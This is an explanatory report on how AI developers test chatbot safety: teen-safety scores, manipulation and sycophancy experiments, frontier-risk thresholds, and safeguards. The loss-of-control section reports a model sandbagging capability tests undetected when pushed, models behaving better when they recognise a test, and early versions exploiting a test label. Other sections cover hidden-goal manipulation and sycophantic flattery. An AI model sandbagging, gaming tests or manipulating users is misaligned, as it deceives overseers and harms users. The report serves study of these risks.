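OpenAI published separate results for teenagers for the first time in August 2026. The prompts come from difficult real conversations, and the rules are stricter than for adults. For instance, the model should not take part in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm but 0.808 on eating disorders, where nearly one reply in five broke the rules. The June version of GPT-5.5 Instant had failed more than a third of the time.

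OpenAI found no statistically significant differences between the old and new models on these tests. That is surprising for a rise of 17 percentage points on eating disorders and suggests that the eating disorder test contains few distinct prompts. The adult test for extremism also seems small, since all six scores in the August table fit a set of 53 prompts. If so, Sol's apparent decline from 0.943 to 0.906 means that it failed five prompts, compared with three for the previous model.

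On 7 October, OpenAI released an update with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and disclosed regressions on its tests for users under 18. Near the top of the scale, a small drop in score can mean a large rise in the failure rate. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.984 on sexual content for teenagers in August. A fall to 0.904 would raise the failure rate from 1.6% to 9.6%, six times as high. Because the prompts are deliberately hard, this would mean that the model had become much worse at handling the requests OpenAI considers most difficult, not that one teenager in ten would get an unsafe reply.

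A lower score also does not necessarily make the product less safe by the same amount. OpenAI adds protections outside the model, including limits on sensitive content for users it believes to be minors, break reminders and parental controls. But some of these depend on identifying who is under 18, so a teenager whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult would miss them.

Comparing the August and October cards directly could also mislead readers. The August section on teenagers covers "disallowed content", while the October section covers "safe completions", a term for replies that help as far as the rules allow. OpenAI cautions that policies, prompts and graders change, so readers should compare models only within the same table.

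Good results for one model also don't carry over to others in its family. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra, the flagship, applied age-appropriate limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Sol and Luna models released in October, about a month after Astra's launch, regressed, so a parent who had read only about Astra would have had the wrong impression of them.

### What a perfect score leaves open

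A model that passes every test prompt may still fail in use. Suppose a developer tests 300 independent prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%. If a million real conversations resembled those prompts, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 unsafe replies.

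The developer would need about 3,000 independent prompts without a failure to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%. Rewording 30 questions a hundred times each would not be enough, because a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. Cards would be more informative if they gave the number of distinct prompts beside every score.

### Whether developers set a pass mark

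OpenAI writes that its tests ensure the model's underlying behaviour "meets our safety bar", but it doesn't give a number for that bar. The August release shows that a statistically significant decline on self-harm doesn't automatically stop a launch. Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published a minimum score for harmful advice either. IBM has published a threshold of 0.8 on AttaQ, but it doesn't cover self-harm separately.

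A fixed minimum score, such as 0.95, could be trivial one year and out of reach the next, because developers keep making their tests harder. It would also give companies a reason to choose easier prompts. A developer could avoid both problems by setting the minimum for each test before running it on the new model, and by publishing its reason whenever it releases a model that falls short. OpenAI nearly did the latter in August, when it disclosed the decline on self-harm and explained why it was going ahead with the release. Without a minimum set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether any score would have led it to wait.

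## Experiments and tests on manipulation

Manipulation is harder to recognise than harmful advice, which a grader can often find by reading one reply. Manipulation does harm by changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and the sentences that cause the change may look ordinary.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and sycophancy

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to move their savings into a risky investment fund. The chatbot persuades them if it gives accurate figures on fees and past losses, and they change their mind after thinking the figures over. It manipulates them if it makes them feel they are letting their children down, so that they invest to get rid of the guilt. It deceives them if it claims the fund has never had a losing year when it has had three. It is sycophantic if they say they have already decided to invest everything and it praises their courage without mentioning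 the risk.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses "persuasion" for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which leaves people free to weigh the evidence, from manipulation, which bypasses their ability to reason, and it counts deception as a type of manipulation. Sycophancy fits this scheme badly because a sycophantic model isn't necessarily steering the user towards a goal. It may only have learned in training that people rate agreement highly, so an experiment that measures movement towards a hidden goal will miss it. Persuasion, manipulation, deception and sycophancy all concern the user, whereas a model that deceives its own developers raises a different problem.

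### Why manipulation is hard to score

A tester can count manipulative techniques in a model's replies or measure how the replies affect people. Counting takes less work, but whether a reply is manipulative depends on context. "You could lose your home if you wait" is good advice for someone facing a court deadline but manipulative if there is no deadline. A promise to always be there for a lonely user may be harmless once but part of a damaging pattern after 500 conversations.

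Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight manipulation techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. This grader was correct about 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. People also disagreed with each other. Agreement was 0.15 between experts and the grader, and slightly below zero between experts and laypeople, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A low count of manipulative replies is weak reassurance if people disagree about which replies are manipulative.

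Measuring how a model affects people requires human participants, a comparison group and, ideally, a second measurement months later. Researchers also can't ethically set out to cause the serious harm they want to prevent.

### Experiments on political opinions

Most experiments have dealt with politics, where researchers can ask people how far they agree with a policy before and after a conversation. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), the preprint of a study that Salvi and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, describes an experiment in which 820 people debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received personal information about the people they debated. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81.7% higher than in debates with humans who did not have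 it. If half of the people in those human debates had moved towards their opponent, this increase in odds would bring the share to about 65%, with a margin of error from 56% to 72%. Without personal information, GPT-4's advantage over humans was small enough to be due to chance.

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 points to its effect on average. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence made a larger difference, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as it could.

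When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims didn't seem to explain why it was persuasive, since telling another model to fabricate information made that model less accurate and no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered most. This makes the result hard to classify as either manipulation or rational persuasion, because evidence appeals to reason, but someone who receives two dozen claims in nine minutes has little chance to check them.

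A model's persuasiveness can also change between updates. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, although Hackenburg and colleagues believed the two were the same size. The later version also made more inaccurate claims. A developer that tested persuasion only at a model's first release would have missed both changes.

### Experts, actions and fading effects

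*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a model to messages of human length, sent at human speed, and compared it with debaters who had received extra coaching. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the other side had lied.

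Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the same issues again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A single conversation can therefore still affect opinions months later, but the headline figures measure the effect at its largest.

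Opinions may also be a poor guide to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), models tried to get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The two experiments involved 14,779 British adults. In the second, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Instructing the models to rely on information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a combination of techniques that included emotional appeals and the prospect of regret.

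The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but they produced signatures mainly among those who did. A company that tested only for changes in opinion could overlook a model that is good at getting sympathetic people to act. In the comparison with experts, participants could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A model also raised these donations by 21 pence per person, three times as much as professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

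### Google DeepMind's tests of manipulation

The studies above mostly measured how much a model could influence people by any means. Akbulut and colleagues tried to isolate manipulation in nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between two invented funds or chose between two invented food supplements.

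One group read cards that favoured one side. A second group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund, and was told not to deceive. A third talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was explicitly told to use manipulative techniques. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who at first leaned away from the option the cards or the model promoted.

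| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and manipulative techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: spent bonus money on a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

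The models had the largest effect in finance and the smallest in health, so good results on medical questions would not show that a model is safe to consult about money. The small effect in health has two possible explanations. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, which may have made the cards unusually convincing, and safety training may have made the model less persuasive on health. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

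The model used manipulative techniques much more often when explicitly instructed to than when given only a hidden goal, but the two versions usually had similar effects on people. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies contained at least one technique with the instructions, compared with 8.8% without them. People were less likely to move towards the model's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations do not show that the techniques caused the outcomes, since a model might appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting.

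The percentages also include people who changed their minds for good reasons. In the finance task, a conversation may have helped participants understand the choice better than a card could. The researchers therefore call this measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoid claiming that everyone who changed their mind had been manipulated. The experiments do show that a company could change what many people choose by giving a chatbot a hidden goal, without telling it to use crude techniques.

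It is less clear how often the model manipulates people when it has no such goal. In simulated policy conversations where its only task was to help someone decide, 1.9% of replies contained one of the techniques. This figure is rough because, when the model did have such a goal, simulated conversations produced at least twice as many manipulative replies as real ones.

### Sycophantic replies

The effects of sycophancy can appear in a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes a live experiment in which people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version rated their willingness to repair the relationship 0.51 points lower and their belief that they were in the right 1.06 points higher. These estimates control for personality and attitudes to AI. Participants reported only their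 intentions, so the results don't show whether they later apologised.

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trains a model on users' ratings could therefore make it more sycophantic by accident. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

Some system cards have since included automated tests for sycophancy. In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. OpenAI's early estimates from live use showed that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. xAI, which used a different test, reported that its sycophancy rate rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 0.23 without it.

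Such tests work best on questions with known answers, where the tester can see whether the model abandons the correct answer to please the user. They work less well on disputes such as a quarrel between sisters, because the model has only one side's account and cannot determine who is right.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards contain little about manipulation of the user, but Google used the DeepMind experiments in its November 2025 documents on Gemini 3 Pro. Google concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for harmful manipulation.

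### What happens in ordinary use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation they wanted to study, whereas most people outside a laboratory ask chatbots about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this difference matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other familiar features, and 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

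For the next eight weeks, one group used a version that secretly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used the normal version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The secret arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secret arguments made a difference of 1 percentage point and the open conversation 21.

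The secret arguments failed partly because people seldom saw them. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it, even though participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week and, from the sixth week, new features encouraged them to talk about the economy. But even among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments, but their views shifted no more. A typical secret argument was also short, at 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation.

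The attempt also made the chatbot seem slightly more biased to people in the secret group, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they didn't use it any less during the experiment, so a company might not notice the damage at first.

This is strong evidence that laboratory effects do not simply carry over to everyday political conversations. A laboratory result of 10 points describes people who agreed to spend several minutes on an argument. Estimating the effect on a whole population also requires knowing how many people have such conversations and how long the effect lasts. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections.

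The experiment doesn't rule out larger effects. It covered one fairly obscure policy and a deliberately restrained chatbot. The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some people read a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their views. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, which Velez and colleagues did not try. They also note that even a very small effect could matter in a close election.

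Personal advice is different because the user raises the subject, which removes the main obstacle in the political experiment. Someone who describes a fight with a partner immediately gives a sycophantic chatbot a chance to flatter them, and may do so every night for months. But there is also less direct evidence, since the sycophancy experiment measured intentions after one conversation and the political experiment didn't involve people who confide in a chatbot. It is reasonable to conclude that flattery can distort a user's judgement of a dispute, though how much damage it does over a year of use is still unknown.

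### Whether to track the risk

Companies disagree about whether a model's ability to influence people should affect its release. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, OpenAI could not release a model that it still rated "High" on persuasion after adding safeguards. It rated GPT-4o "Medium" on persuasion after the model's text was more persuasive than human writing in three of twelve comparisons.

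OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revised framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as labels that show where content came from. It didn't specify which criteria persuasion failed. The requirement that a risk be immediate or impossible to remedy seems most likely, since opinions change gradually and often change back.

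Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the removal of persuasion, which he considered one of the best features of the original framework and which other companies' frameworks lacked. OpenAI had not even kept it among the risks it promised to research further under the new framework. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

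Google moved in the opposite direction five months later, when Google DeepMind (2025) announced a new capability threshold for harmful manipulation. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Google reasons that such misuse could cause large-scale harm. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory".

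The two frameworks now require different things before release:

- OpenAI's framework requires no test of persuasion. The company instead relies on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, many of which can only begin after release.
- Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, with a possible exception for low-risk access such as a small group of trusted testers. If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google must judge that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing it more widely.

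Google's rule leaves the company considerable discretion. If rival models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company can take that into account and may decide that its own release adds little risk.

The EU Code of Practice narrows the disagreement because OpenAI, as a signatory, must still assess harmful manipulation and decide whether the risk is acceptable before it puts a model on the European market. The AI Act also bans some manipulative practices when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, experiments can't ethically cause such harm, so developers have to infer the risk from small changes in belief and small sums of money.

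The field experiment partly supports OpenAI's position, because secret political persuasion had a much smaller effect than many people feared. This is a reason not to rank persuasion with biological weapons, but it is a weak reason to stop measuring it, especially when an update can make a model noticeably more persuasive. Google's approach is better at catching such a change, but its threshold concerns large-scale misuse by people. Neither company's framework therefore covers a chatbot whose flattery dissuades one user from making peace with a relative.

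## Tests for severe misuse and loss of control

Companies wrote their safety frameworks mainly for rare but very large harms, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, an attack on a power grid or a model that its developer can no longer control. Developers can't stage these events to see whether a model would cause them, so they test for abilities that would make such events more likely.

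### From a test score to a safeguard

A safety framework starts with a capability threshold, a written description of a dangerous level of ability. The developer then picks tests related to that ability and decides what score on each would be worrying. OpenAI calls these scores "indicative thresholds" because a model that passes one may not have reached the capability threshold. Staff judge whether it has by weighing the scores together with experts' opinions. If it has, the framework requires stronger safeguards.

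GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, reached a threshold in all three categories that the company tracks.

| Category | Rating | Meaning of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal |
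| Biology and chemistry | High | The model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
| AI self-improvement | High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |

The definition of self-improvement comes from the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day as Astra, got the same ratings for cybersecurity and biology but stayed below High for self-improvement. OpenAI released both models with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

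The previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI also rated it High for biology. Its September card shows how OpenAI used scores to decide on both ratings.

### Cybersecurity

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in an upcoming model. It then slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, according to Axios.

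The standard tests had become too easy to be conclusive. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI warned that material the model had seen in training might account for part of this score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it also discovered two previously unknown flaws.

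The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave the model a goal, source code and common research tools, but no advice. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that version. In a separate test, the model gained extra privileges on a well-protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

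Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. However, it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

These results may not meet a strict reading of the definition, which refers to "many" hardened systems and flaws of "all severity levels". The published laboratory tests show success against only one browser and one operating system, so a strict reader could have rated the model High. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading and gave a higher rating. That seems right, because risking attacks on hospitals and banks would be worse than wasting some of the company's time and money.

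### Biology and chemistry

OpenAI assumes that novices who want to make a known biological weapon lack practical laboratory skill more than facts, so it tests whether a model can find out why an experiment went wrong. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results on the four tests for the High level.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
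| Virology problems | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer, so the score is an upper limit on what the model knows. By this count, the model passed three of the four thresholds. It would otherwise have missed the threshold for hands-on knowledge, where it refused 16 of the 60 questions. OpenAI called the High rating a precaution and wrote that laboratory studies with people might change it.

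Three of these thresholds equal a score that only the top fifth of experts reach, but the capability threshold concerns what novices can do with a model's help. A model that outscores most virologists on written questions may still be unable to teach a beginner to keep cells alive, so the High rating depends heavily on OpenAI's assumption about what limits novices.

The Critical level covers models that could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI now tests for this level by asking models to predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. GPT-6 Astra scored below all four indicative thresholds. It came closest on a test of virus shells used in gene therapy, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Sol scored 0.529 on the same test.

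OpenAI says the thresholds for the three newest tests were difficult to set. It based them on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and used other evidence as well for one of the tests. It also retired two older tests. GPT-6 Astra scored zero on one of these, compared with 7.6% for Sol. Some unfinished versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test's software that each problem had only one right answer, which the test was not meant to reveal.

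The evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra points to little change in biology. Mowshowitz describes slightly lower scores on the High tests and small net progress on the Critical ones. He doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating but is "not so confident" of this. OpenAI also had two leading pandemic scientists try to get ideas for new threats from a version without biological safeguards. Turner quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. Another new test measures how much of several weeks' laboratory work the model can do by itself in a simulation. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

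SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) broadly agrees. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had access to the model from 26 October and found mixed changes in ability but no distinct jump. It also reported a gap in the model's refusals, which OpenAI fixed before release.

### AI self-improvement

A model that speeds up AI research could shorten the time a company has to notice and fix dangerous abilities in its next model. OpenAI tests for this with tasks from its own work, such as finding bugs in research experiments, making code run faster on its hardware and training small language models. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of 41 debugging problems that had taken experienced researchers hours or days. That score was below OpenAI's indicative threshold, and in September the company rated the model below High.

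GPT-6.2 Astra reached High only 75 days later. OpenAI separates the tests it used for this rating from "informational" ones, which give background. In response to the rating, OpenAI tightened monitoring and added checks of the model's alignment, though Mowshowitz doubts that these would be enough "if it mattered most".

The definition of High concerns the productivity of a whole research staff, which tests on individual tasks measure only indirectly. If researchers spend most of their time deciding which experiments to run, a model that fixes most bugs might save them little time. A model could also save a lot of time despite failing many tasks, because its mistakes are quick to check.

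### Models that act against instructions

OpenAI has no separate capability threshold for loss of control. It treats a model's own unauthorised actions as one of two main routes to severe cyber harm, alongside deliberate misuse. Developers look for such actions in simulations like OpenAI's mock workplaces, and also test whether a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would detect them.

Besides behaving better when it recognises a test, a model could deliberately do badly on a capability test to appear below a threshold. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to do this, the model could avoid detection. This shows that the model can hide its abilities when told to, but it doesn't show that it does so by choice. Still, the result makes every low score on a test for a dangerous ability weaker evidence that the model lacks that ability, and Mowshowitz raised this worry about GPT-6.2 Astra's biology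 results.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses loss of control through a long written argument, which makes eight claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Later claims include that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from more limited misalignment. This format makes it easier for critics to see which claim they reject. The report also lists weak points in the argument, including the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly as models grow. It includes a review of the argument by Claude. Such a review can catch errors, but it is poor evidence on whether to trust Claude.

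### Anthropic's and Google's judgements

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November, it concluded that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

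Anthropic's CB-1 is close to OpenAI's High level, but CB-2 depends on whether a model could do an expert's job, while OpenAI's Critical level depends on whether it could help an expert create a new threat. A model that made a skilled virologist much more dangerous, but was of little use without one, could be Critical at OpenAI and below CB-2 at Anthropic. The two companies' ratings therefore don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.2 are equally capable.

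Google calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each one as an early warning. In November 2025, it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had reached none of the critical levels. That judgement doesn't apply to the Gemini 4 models.

Anthropic's position on AI research changed within weeks. In its September card, it rated Mythos 5.1 well below its human researchers. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. On 10 November, the day after announcing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not say that current models had already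 produced the speed-up.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Most tests for weapons risk measure what a model can answer, and developers infer from this what a person could do with the answers. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly measured how access to models affected what people could do. From June to August 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on tasks that together stood in for a difficult virology procedure. The researchers randomly chose which novices could use language models, and the rest had only the internet.

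Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference easily explained by chance. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences were not statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

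The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It also shows that written tests can give the wrong impression. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, while the trial was under way, partly because the models answered laboratory questions well.

The trial does not rule out a smaller effect, even for those models, because so few people finished the core tasks that a trial of this size would usually have missed a doubling of the success rate. A doubling might matter a great deal if many people tried.

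The results apply even less to the models of late 2026, which are better at troubleshooting and can work as agents for hours. People have also had more practice using them. The user's manual skill may matter less too if a model can run automated laboratory equipment. A new trial could test whether these changes matter, but Hong and colleagues published about six months after their experiment ended, and developers had released stronger models by then. Companies therefore still need proxy tests for release decisions, and occasional trials can show whether the proxies predict what people can do.

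### Grades for twelve safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. For each company and criterion, the researchers gave a score, quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

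Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with known methods. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest for governance, at 20% versus 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audits.

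All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving any measurable condition. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified. A framework can therefore have detailed thresholds for weapons and hacking but no procedure for noticing a new kind of harm.

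The percentages depend on a demanding standard that SaferAI helped to write, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They graded written commitments, so a careless company with a precise framework would outscore a careful company with a vague one. Some companies have also revised their frameworks since then. The findings are most useful for identifying practices that outsiders can't hold a company to because its framework doesn't clearly commit to them.

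### Companies as judges of their own thresholds

Critics object that the company that profits from a release also sets the thresholds, chooses the tests, interprets the scores and can change the rules. Anthropic, for example, updated its thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its last two risk reports. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

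Self-assessment can also go wrong when a company acts in good faith. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an 11-month gap in safeguards and downgraded a verdict the company had given in February. METR later concluded that the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

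The companies' main defence is that fixed rules would soon be useless. OpenAI has replaced tests that became too easy or turned out to be flawed, and it expects to change its methods and thresholds as it learns more. It consults outside experts on where to set the thresholds and pays for outside tests. Companies can also point to decisions that went against their commercial interest, such as the slower release of GPT-6 Astra and the High rating for self-improvement. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic, gave OpenAI credit for "admitting this rather than dodging".

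This is a good reason to change the tests but a weaker reason to leave the final decision to the company. OpenAI could replace an outdated test and still let an independent body confirm the rating. Companies can also disclose each change, as Anthropic does by listing policy changes in its risk reports, so that readers can judge whether a new threshold is stricter or looser.

California can fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises, because violations are easier to prove when a company has promised to stop at a specific score than when it has promised to act "as appropriate".

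## Safety techniques available at release and the evidence that they work

When a model reaches a threshold that requires stronger safeguards, its developer can train the model to behave differently or add protections around it. Trained behaviour carries over to every product built on the model, though jailbreaks can sometimes bypass it. Protections such as filters and age checks work only on services the developer controls, but the developer can change them without retraining the model.

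### What was available, and when

The table shows when each technique first appeared in public and its first documented use in a chatbot for the general public. Companies don't always say which safeguards they use, so some of these techniques may have been in products earlier.

| Technique | First public description | First documented use in a consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
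| Filtering of training data | October 2019 | ChatGPT with GPT-4, March 2023 |
| Moderation filter built on a language model | August 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Training against written principles | December 2022 | Claude, March 2023 |
| Reasoning about safety rules | September 2024 | ChatGPT with o1-preview, September 2024 |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
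| Safe completions | August 2025 | ChatGPT with GPT-5, August 2025 |
| Routing of sensitive conversations | September 2025 | ChatGPT, September 2025 |
| Probes that read a model's internal activity | 2016 | Gemini, by January 2026 |
| Account suspension | Older than chatbots | ChatGPT, by March 2023 |
| Parental controls | Older than chatbots | Character.AI (reports to parents), March 2025 |
| Age prediction | Older than chatbots | Character.AI, late 2025 |
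| Identity checks for sensitive abilities | Older than chatbots | ChatGPT (cybersecurity work), February 2026 |

A company releasing a chatbot in May 2024, when GPT-4o came out, could have filtered its training data, trained the model on human preferences and written principles, run a moderation filter and suspended abusive accounts. It could also have offered parental controls from the start, since they needed no new research. OpenAI first described training a model to reason about safety rules in September 2024, and safe completions in August 2025. Courts decide whether leaving out a known safeguard is a legal fault.

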